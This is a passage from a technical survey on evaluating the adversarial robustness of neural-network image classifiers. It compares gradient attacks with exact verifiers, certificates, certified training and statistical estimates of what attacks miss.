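The misses were concentrated on images whose minimum distortion was close to the budget. PGD finds a damaging change only if its starting point leads uphill to one. If the smallest damaging change is far below the budget, the allowed box usually contains many damaging changes and many starting points that lead to them, but if it is only just within the budget, the damaging changes may occupy a small region near the edge of the box.

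For example, suppose a classifier with the V-shaped loss errs when the loss is above 2, which first happens 0.89 to the left of the starting image. A random start leads to the error 17% of the time with a budget of 0.9 and 33% of the time with a budget of 1.8.

To check this explanation, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by their exact minimum distortion and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget. But among images with the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on networks trained for larger budgets, although it had a larger box to search. The training itself seems to have made the damaging changes harder to find, so the budget alone can't explain the fall from 89% to 57%.

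They also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many minimum distortions as possible just inside the budget. Such a network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable. Ordinary robust training might do some of this by accident, because it increases the minimum distortions and some may end up just below the budget.

When an attack misses errors, the less robust of two networks can also look better. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compares PGD with exact verification on networks whose weights and activations take only two values. At the smallest limit tested on input changes, training against larger changes raised the accuracy that the verifier could prove but lowered the accuracy under PGD.

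### Stronger attacks on the same networks

The PGD attack that Tjeng and colleagues used was weak by current standards, and later attacks closed the gap on two of their CIFAR-10 networks. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked both networks with AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each using 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then ran a newer verifier on the images that had withstood the attacks.

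On the smaller network, at a budget of 2/255, the older PGD attack found an error rate of 48.2%. The newer attacks found 49.85%, which was all the error there was, because the verifier proved every remaining image safe. The older PGD found 85% of the error that an attack could add. On the larger network, which has 107,496 ReLUs, the newer attacks left only one of 10,000 images undecided.

Both networks were easy to verify because of how their developers trained them. Zhang and colleagues also tested six adversarially trained networks, and on these the attacks failed on many images that the verifier could not prove safe. They then searched these undecided images with a new attack called BaB-Attack and, separately, with Tjeng and colleagues' method, run on a standard solver.

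| Network | Vulnerable images found by the usual attacks | Undecided images | Broken by the standard solver | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

BaB-Attack searches over patterns of active and inactive neurons, whereas PGD searches over images. It fixes the state of a few ReLUs at a time and computes a lower bound on the margin for each combination. A positive bound means no image with those neuron states can fool the classifier, so the attack discards the combination. It concentrates on the combinations with the most negative bounds and passes the most promising ones to a mixed-integer solver.

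The attack also keeps a pool of near misses, images that almost fool the classifier, and records which neurons each one activates. Starting from one of these images, it frees the neurons whose state differs across the pool, keeps the others fixed, and has the solver search for a better combination. On MNIST B, BaB-Attack broke 32 images with this step and only 10 without it. Running PGD again from the near misses didn't help, because earlier attacks had already improved them as much as gradient steps could.

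Zhang and colleagues also tried other attacks on the undecided images, including versions of AutoAttack and Square Attack with more computing time. Square Attack did best of these, but broke only seven images across the six networks, compared with 88 for BaB-Attack. BaB-Attack took between about half a minute and three minutes on average when it succeeded, and could run for up to an hour when it didn't. In principle, it could prove an image safe by searching every combination, but this would usually take far too long, so its failure to break an image doesn't show that the image is safe.

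These results show that on MNIST A, the usual attacks found at least 97% of the vulnerable images that the network classified correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10 F, they found between 78% and 99.4% of such images, depending on how many of the undecided images are vulnerable.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can also know the right answer by building it into the network. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks on random data and planted ten errors in each. They placed each error near the edge of the allowed box and trained the network to misclassify that input by a very small margin, while using adversarial training to remove any errors that PGD could find.

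Zhou and colleagues then searched around each planted error using AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks found no damaging change for 206 of the 260 errors, even though the inputs had only 10 to 75 features, far fewer than an MNIST image. A change of less than 0.001 per feature was typically enough to turn a planted error back into a correct answer on the two networks where they measured this.

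The 206 failures show that a tiny network with usable gradients can withstand AutoAttack and a very long PGD run and still be vulnerable. We can't use them to estimate how often attacks fail on ordinary networks, because these networks were designed to defeat the attacks.

Zhou and colleagues planted the errors to test verifiers, and three well-known verifiers wrongly "proved" some of these inputs safe. Two of the verifiers used the same software library, which contained a false assumption about one type of pooling layer. An exact answer therefore depends on the verifier having no such bugs, at least when the answer is that no damaging change exists.

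An annual competition for verifiers has since adopted the test. In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case contains a damaging change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a second type of network and notes that other benchmarks still usually lack known answers for their hard cases.

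### From small networks to large ones

Exact answers are easiest to get on networks where attacks should also come close to the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same architecture, both trained to resist changes of up to 0.1. One was trained by lowering a provable upper bound on the loss, and the other by adversarial training. In the first, an average of 121 ReLUs could switch within the budget, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In the adversarially trained network, 546 could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds. When few ReLUs can switch, the network is close to linear within the budget, so the gradient is a better guide to the worst case. Results from networks with complete answers may therefore overstate how close attacks usually come to the worst case.

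Leaving out unsolved images probably has a similar effect, but the age of the attacks has the opposite one. The misses of 11% to 43% in Tjeng and colleagues' results come from a version of PGD that Zhang and colleagues' attacks clearly beat on two of the same networks, so subtracting a similar percentage from a modern AutoAttack result would be a mistake.

For a large image classifier, I expect a good ensemble of attacks to miss fewer errors than the older PGD did, unless the model masks its gradients. But this is a guess, because the largest network in these comparisons was trained to be easy to verify. Zhang and colleagues say their method isn't meant for large vision models that current verifiers can't handle.

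Newer attacks can be scored against exact answers on small networks. Marro and Lombardi published their minimums and the adversarial images as a dataset, UG100, for this purpose. The optimality scores that Scionis and colleagues reported in 2026 are still relative to a pool of attacks rather than to exact answers.

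## Bounding the worst case from above

A complete verifier runs out of time on most large networks. Computing a certificate often takes much less time, because it requires only an upper bound on the damage, not the exact value.

### Three bounds on one neuron

The V-shaped loss L(x) = x + 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6) is simple enough to bound by hand. With a budget of 1 around x = 0, its maximum is 3, at x = −1, but PGD stops at x = 1, where the loss is 1.

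Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| −x − 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| ReLU(−x − 0.6) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6) | 0 | 4 |
| L(x) | −1 | 5 |

This proves that no allowed change can raise the loss above 5. The bound is too high because the last step adds the largest value of x (1) to the largest value of the ReLU term (4), although these occur at opposite ends of the budget. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of each quantity but loses the fact that both depend on the same x. Together, this bound and the PGD result show only that the worst-case impact is between 1 and 5.

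Splitting the budget at x = −0.6, where the neuron switches, gives the exact maximum of 3, as it did for the mixed-integer solver. The method must also use the fact that the neuron is active from −1 to −0.6, which makes L the straight line −9x − 6 there. Intervals alone would still give an upper bound of −0.6 + 4 = 3.4 on that part.

Intervals would also get close to 3 if the input range were cut into enough pieces. With pieces of width w, the bound is 3 + w, so 20 pieces of width 0.1 give 3.1. This works poorly with many inputs, because even cutting each of 784 pixel ranges in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

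A linear relaxation needs no cuts. It replaces the ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line that joins the two ends of the graph gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1.6 and u = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.2z + 0.32. Substituting z = −x − 0.6 turns this into 0.2 − 0.2x, so

L(x) ≤ x + 10(0.2 − 0.2x) = 2 − x

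The largest value of 2 − x within the budget is 3, at x = −1. The relaxation gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic because it keeps x as a variable until the end, so part of the x in one term cancels the x in the other. It also gives the attacker an input to try. Running the network at x = −1 gives a loss of 3, so the lower bound matches the upper bound.

### Why deep networks are harder to bound

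The line is exact at the two ends of the neuron's range and too high in between. The worst case of L happens to lie at one end, so the relaxation costs nothing. Two neurons with opposite signs are enough to change this. Consider

H(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x)

for x between −1 and 1. H climbs to 0.5 at x = 0 and then falls. Intervals give an upper bound of 1.5. In the relaxation, ReLU(x + 0.5) is at most 0.75(x + 1). The other term is subtracted, so it needs a lower bound, and ReLU(x) is at least 0 and at least x. The highest value that these constraints allow is 0.75, which is 50% above the true maximum.

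Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(H(x) − 0.6). Its output is always 0, because H never exceeds 0.5. But a method that uses only the bound H ≤ 0.75 must allow for outputs of up to 0.15, so it has to relax this neuron too. The error of a relaxed ReLU is largest at z = 0, where the line is −ul/(u − l) too high, and this error doubles if l and u both double. Loose bounds in one layer therefore widen the ranges in the next, and the errors build up with depth.

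### The main methods and their costs

The method that needs the least compute is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies the interval calculation above to each layer in turn. It stores only two numbers per neuron, but its bounds are usually very loose unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

Linear bound propagation, as in the CROWN method, bounds each ReLU with one line above and one below. It starts from the margin and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the input remains. The worst case of that function then follows from the formula for linear classifiers. The lower line can be any αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. For H, a slope of 0 gives a bound of 1.5, 1 gives 2, and 0.375 gives 0.75. α-CROWN uses gradient steps to find good slopes. If this search stops early, the bound is looser than it could be but still valid.

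Using both lower lines at once, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, gives the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. Each bound then requires solving a linear program instead of doing a few multiplications.

Semidefinite relaxation also accounts for how neurons vary together. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and the last condition contains products of unknowns. The relaxation collects all such products in a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, as every genuine matrix of products is. The resulting bounds are usually tighter than those from linear relaxations. But the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes that the computation required limits the method on deeper networks.

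The verifier α,β-CROWN tightens its relaxation by branch and bound, splitting on neurons as Tjeng and colleagues' solver does. It bounds each case by linear bound propagation on a graphics processor, which is much faster than solving a linear program. One split at x = 0 is enough for H. When x ≤ 0, the subtracted neuron is off, and the line above the other neuron bounds H by 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 0.5. When x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and H is 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5. Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier can still run out of time on hard inputs.

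### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote shares only slightly. The method does not require analysing the network's layers.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has probability p > 0.5, no change shorter than

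σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p, and length means straight-line distance.

The method estimates p from samples because nobody knows its exact value. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies. We can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. More samples would raise this radius, but no finite number of them can show that p is 1.

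Unlike the other methods' guarantees, this one has a small chance of being wrong, here at most one in a thousand per input, and it covers the vote rather than the underlying network. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to deploy the vote, which means classifying many copies of every input.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) notes that the method is most effective when the budget limits straight-line distance. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.74, so a radius of 1.23 would not cover that per-pixel budget.

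### When a certificate fails

Failing to certify an input does not prove that it is vulnerable, just as failing to attack it does not prove that it is robust. If a classifier errs only when L is above 4, the input is robust because L never exceeds 3. But the interval bound on L is 5, which is too high to prove this.

In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A linear relaxation certified 14% of the inputs, a semidefinite relaxation certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. The linear method therefore failed to certify at least 22% of the inputs even though they were robust, and the semidefinite method failed to certify at least 14%. The semidefinite bounds are tighter in theory, but the solver often failed to converge.

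As with attacks, it helps to keep the best result for each input. Running the faster method first also cut the total time from 156 minutes to 72, because the slower method had fewer inputs left to examine.

The choice of certification method matters even more if the developers trained the network for a particular one. Such a network often gets good bounds from that method and poor ones from others, so a low certified accuracy may reflect a mismatch between how the network was trained and how it was certified.

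### How much of the distance comes from the attack

When an attack's lower bound and a certificate's upper bound are far apart, the attack may have missed damaging changes, the certificate may be loose, or both. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much of the gap comes from loose certificates in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large family of published methods cannot beat the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. They then computed this limit for a range of networks by solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

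The tightest relaxation was only a little better than a fast approximation by Wong and Kolter. For ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues compared the largest budget the relaxations could certify with the smallest damaging change PGD found. On MNIST, PGD's figure was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified figure for all networks.

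Such a ratio reflects both how far PGD overshot the true minimum distortion and how far the certified budget fell short of it. Marro and Lombardi found an average PGD overshoot of 11% on small MNIST networks. If that applied here, a ratio of 5 would mean that the true minimum was about 4.5 times the certified budget. The relaxation is therefore probably the larger source of the gap, but we can't be sure without exact distortions for these images.

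Salman and colleagues did have exact worst-case error rates for some networks. The table shows results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained separately for each budget with Wong and Kolter's method. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Budget | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Bound from the tightest relaxation | Missed by PGD | Added by the relaxation |
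|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.06 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.32 | 0.45 |

At a budget of 0.1, the relaxation caused nearly three quarters of the difference between attack and certificate, but at the larger budgets PGD caused most of it. The fast approximation was looser, and at a budget of 0.2 it added 5.34 points instead of 1.17.

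These networks make the relaxation look tighter than it usually is, because they were trained to lower its bound. On an adversarially trained network of the same size, at a budget of 0.1, PGD found an error of 15.86% and the tightest relaxation gave an upper bound of 61.59%. The exact solver left many images undecided after an hour each, so it could only place the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%. At least 27 of the 46 percentage points between PGD's error and the relaxation's bound were therefore due to the relaxation being loose.

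The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU on its own. Semidefinite relaxation can get past it, and so can branch and bound.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Each problem in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven in 2025. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

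The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 damaging inputs. It left 209 problems (6.2%) unsettled. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

On a set of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple ran PGD and then linear bound propagation, without branch and bound. It found 662 damaging inputs and proved 161 problems safe. α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, also found 662 damaging inputs and proved the other 418 problems safe. PGD had therefore found a damaging input wherever one existed, but linear bound propagation alone had failed to prove safety for 257 of the 418 safe problems.

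A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on the network with 138 million parameters, though some of them allowed changes to only one pixel. Two small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each, accounted for 77 of the 209 unsettled problems. The number of neurons that can switch within the budget matters more than size, as in Tjeng and colleagues' tests. The type of operation also matters more, since transformers contain many operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

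The 6.2% comes partly from problem sets whose organisers had removed the easy cases, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary inputs. For the transformers, they dropped every image that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and every image that a simple relaxation could certify. A separate test on complete test sets is more representative. It ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be certifiable, using 10,000 images per network and allowing 1,000 seconds per image. It left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided, ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

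The organisers check a damaging input by running the network on it. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the network's output, computed with a fixed software version, had to violate the property. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that returned the input still got its points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had claimed a proof.

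The competition had no similar check for proofs. It accepted a claimed proof unless some tool produced a valid counterexample. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a claim shown to be false lost 150. On the 200 transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed a proof every time, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT received full marks because no tool had a counterexample. But it was penalised ten times on other problem sets, which is a reason for caution about the proofs that only ACT claimed. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

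### Training networks for certificates

A developer can make certificates easier to obtain by training the network for them. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound.

The loosest bound, IBP, works best for this purpose. De Palma attributes this to its smoothness, since bounds from tighter relaxations change more abruptly with the weights and are harder to minimise. But training on IBP alone makes the network much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, it gives 67.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.0% certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves safe.

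Newer methods minimise a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP bound. Because this average is not itself a bound on the worst case, a verifier has to certify each image after training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes one such method, AD-CERT. It first trains a teacher network adversarially. A student network then learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones, while the IBP term keeps the student easy to verify.

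The table compares AD-CERT with the best networks from the VNN-COMP test on complete test sets. For AD-CERT, attacked accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. For the competition networks, it is the certified accuracy plus the share of images the verifier left undecided.

| Images and budget | Network | Unaltered | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
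| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | VNN-COMP | 83.54% | 72.62% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | VNN-COMP | 57.19% | 36.83% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | VNN-COMP | 41.89% | 32.36% | 28.35% |

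Each network's robust accuracy lies between its last two figures. On the AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.85 points. For MNIST at 0.1, it missed at most two images in 10,000.

An older network, SortNet, still has a higher certified accuracy (40.39%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its design ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a prediction is provably robust if the top score leads the next by more than twice the budget. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

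Getting these guarantees greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's teacher classifies 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, about 20 points more than the student. Under AutoAttack, the teacher still classifies 41.99% correctly, compared with 36.69% for the student. But Melis and colleagues tried to certify the teacher on the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and could not certify any. The teacher's robust accuracy could be well below 41.99%, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is more robust.

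On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the student is more robust than the teacher by at least 0.15 percentage points. The student's certified accuracy is 93.98%, while AutoAttack reduced the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank networks differently. De Palma's method, CC-DIST, has the student copy the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods under the same setup for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.97% for CC-DIST and 68.38% for AD-CERT. Certified accuracy was 59.80% for CC-DIST and 65.20% for AD-CERT. AD-CERT has the better guarantee, but the CC-DIST network may still be more robust.

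### Proofs and real hardware

Most proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds its results, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order the user doesn't control.

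In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a proof about the real-number network need not hold for the deployed one. To deceive verifiers, they built networks whose behaviour depended on rounding differences, and none of the verifiers they tested was reliable for every deployment. On an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so the risk is greatest for inputs that a verifier certifies by a very small margin. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds would hold for a deployed network if its hardware always performed operations in the same known order and the verifier used the same order, precision and rounding rules.

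## Estimating what the search has missed

For most large networks, neither an exact answer nor a useful certificate is available. The attacker then has only the record of the search, such as the final loss of each restart, and perhaps some gradients sampled at random points. Several methods use this evidence to estimate how much the search has missed.

### Losses that cluster

Mądry and colleagues took the closely clustered losses of their 100,000 PGD starts as a sign that better maxima are hard to reach. The runs had reached many separate maxima, since their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the allowed box and the loss dipped between them. Even in these dips, the loss stayed well above the loss at a random point.

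If a share p of starting points leads to a loss above some level, the probability that n independent starts include none of those points is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100,000 starts, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to a higher loss than the highest one found. This bound holds for any loss function, but it doesn't limit how much higher those losses could be. It comes from the number of starts and would be the same if the 100,000 losses had been widely spread instead of clustered.

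Losses from repeated runs can cluster far below the maximum. If we add up 1,000 copies of the V-shaped loss L instead of ten, PGD reaches 1,400 on average out of a maximum of 3,000, because only about 20% of the inputs end at the higher peak. Nearly all of 100,000 runs end between 1,300 and 1,500, because each total adds up many independent successes and failures. Pixels in a real image interact, so an image classifier may not behave like this, but we can't tell from the spread of the losses alone whether it does.

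Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, later caused more errors on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defence than any gradient attack in AutoAttack. Their conjecture covers only attacks that rely on gradients, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the result means that clustered PGD losses are a poor basis for a claim about robust accuracy.

A best result that has stopped improving is also weak evidence that the search is near the maximum. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (De Amorim, 2026) studies restarts of an algorithm that sorts data into groups, but part of its argument applies to any independent restarts. Each of r runs is equally likely to be the single best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most 1/r. After 100 restarts, an attacker would need more than 170 additional restarts to expect one more improvement. The curve of best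 results therefore flattens even if the search is still far from the maximum.

### Counting the maxima

If repeated runs keep returning to the same few maxima, there may be few others to find. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, turned this idea into formulas in the 1980s. They assume that, before any runs, every number of maxima is equally likely, and so is every way of dividing the starting points among them. Bayes' theorem then updates these assumptions with the results. If n runs have found w distinct maxima, then

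expected number of maxima = w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2)

expected share of starting points that lead to unseen maxima = w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1))

Suppose ten runs on L all end at a loss of 1, which happens about 11% of the time. With n = 10 and w = 1, the rule gives an expected number of maxima of 1.3 and an expected unseen share of 2.2%. L actually has two maxima, and the unseen share is 20%. Under the rule's assumptions, the maximum found has an 80% chance of being the only one, and the unseen share has about a 3% chance of being 20% or more.

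The calculation without those assumptions is much more cautious. A share of 26% would escape ten runs 5% of the time, so ten identical results rule out only larger shares at the usual 95% level. De Amorim describes a rule by Corominas that uses the same formula to choose the number of restarts in advance:

number of restarts = ln α / ln(1 − p)

Here α is the accepted chance of missing a share p. With α at 5%, ruling out a share of 1% takes 299 restarts.

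The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the number of runs. When ten runs all give the same outcome, it is zero, which is even further from the truth than 2.2%. De Amorim warns that the estimate is unreliable with few runs, and so combines it with other bounds.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan's rule works better when the runs find more distinct maxima. On the sum of ten copies of L, 100 restarts find about 63 of the 1,024 maxima. The rule estimates the unseen share at 41%, close to the true figure of about 46%, but it estimates only 178 maxima in total.

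An attacker can be far from the worst case even when the estimate of the unseen share is accurate. Suppose we group those 100 runs by final loss and they have found the six values from 10 to 20. The rule gives an unseen share of 0.4%, and the true share is 0.6%, but that 0.6% includes the global maximum of 30. The formulas estimate how often another run would find something new, and they don't use the heights of the peaks.

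For image classifiers, the rule often can't be used in this form. The maxima that Mądry and colleagues found were so far apart that nearly every run may have ended at a different one. Then w is close to n, and the denominator of the first formula is zero or negative. The rule also needs a great many runs when a function has many maxima. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) notes that rules of this type can require more searches than the square of the number of optima found. For the ten-input sum, an attacker who had found all 1,024 maxima would still need about 2.1 million runs in total to bring the expected number of unseen maxima below one half.

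The rule can also stop a search too early on small problems. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) considers a crystal with six energy minima. The rule requires 92 searches once all six are known, but a third of the trials with random starting points would have stopped before finding them all. Boender and Rinnooy Kan tested four versions of their rule on functions with two to ten minima. On the function with ten, only one version kept the search going long enough, and it ran twice as long as necessary. They say that repeated local search can never give an absolute guarantee when the number of optima is unknown.

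### Estimating the steepest slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, which estimates the minimum distortion without running an attack. Suppose an image has margin g, and within a distance R of it the margin never changes by more than K per unit of distance. Then among changes no larger than R, none smaller than g/K can bring the margin to zero.

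K is the size of the largest gradient anywhere within distance R, so finding it is another maximisation problem. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation of K within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

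CLEVER therefore estimates K from samples. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the largest gradient size from each batch. Extreme value theory describes the distributions that such maxima can follow. They fitted one with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull distribution, and used that upper end as K. The fitted distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, but a good fit to the sampled gradients can't rule out a small, steep region where no sample landed.

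If the estimate of K is right, the score is a valid lower bound, though often a loose one. Suppose a classifier errs when L is above 2, and the search region is again x from −1 to 1. The steepest slope is 9, and the loss has to rise by 2 from its starting value of 0, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. The true minimum distortion is 0.89, which is higher because the slope is 9 only on the far side of the V, while the calculation uses 9 for the whole distance.

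In their work on fast certificates, Weng and colleagues compared the score with exact answers for small MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. They averaged the per-pixel distortions over 100 images.

| Network | Certificate | CLEVER | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Three layers | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

CLEVER was about 45% too low on average, while the attack was 4% too high on one network and 19% too high on the other. Even with a low average, the score can be too high for some images. For up to 25% of images on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, it was higher than the straight-line distance an attack needed, which proves that it was not a lower bound for those images. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences on Inception-v3 were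 fairly small, but a better attack might have found larger ones.

Jordan and Dimakis computed K exactly on small networks to check the estimates. On networks that told 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of K was 37% too low on average. An error of that size makes g/K 59% too high. Using the largest gradient in a random sample as the estimate took about a sixtieth of the time and gave a result 42% too low, so CLEVER's curve fitting improved accuracy only a little. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

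Estimates with a small average error can also include a very large one. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), CLEVER's estimates of K differed from those of a method with guaranteed bounds by only about 1% on average. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER gave about 127, although its estimates at all other times were below 4. The guaranteed method showed that 127 was wrong, which CLEVER's output alone could not have shown.

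### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow's example puts a staircase function, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The gradient is zero on every step of the staircase, and random samples almost never land exactly on a jump. CLEVER therefore estimates K as zero and gives the highest possible score, R, although the network is about as vulnerable as before.

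The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory allows. Random samples can still miss the ramps. If the ramps cover one ten-millionth of a single input's range, 512,000 samples have only about a 5% chance of hitting one. Rounding in computer arithmetic can unintentionally have a similar effect, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens.

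*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for developers who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER uses the network's scores rather than its probabilities, which avoids the rounding problem behind defensive distillation. Its random samples are also likely to land outside any small region where the gradients are masked. For a staircase function, the developer can use BPDA, which replaces the rounding step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients.

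The test used a 121-layer ImageNet network and 100 images, with a random target class for each image. Masking no longer raised the average score, which was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 when the network first reduced each colour channel to three bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

The reply answers the staircase example but not the wider objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knew what was masking the gradients and could remove it. A developer who doesn't know that the gradients are masked will still get a high score and no warning, just as with a failed attack.

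### Planting hard cases

All of these methods work on a network as it is. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) instead plant difficult examples in the training data and test how the defence handles them. They borrowed the idea from machine learning privacy audits, where planted examples are called canaries.

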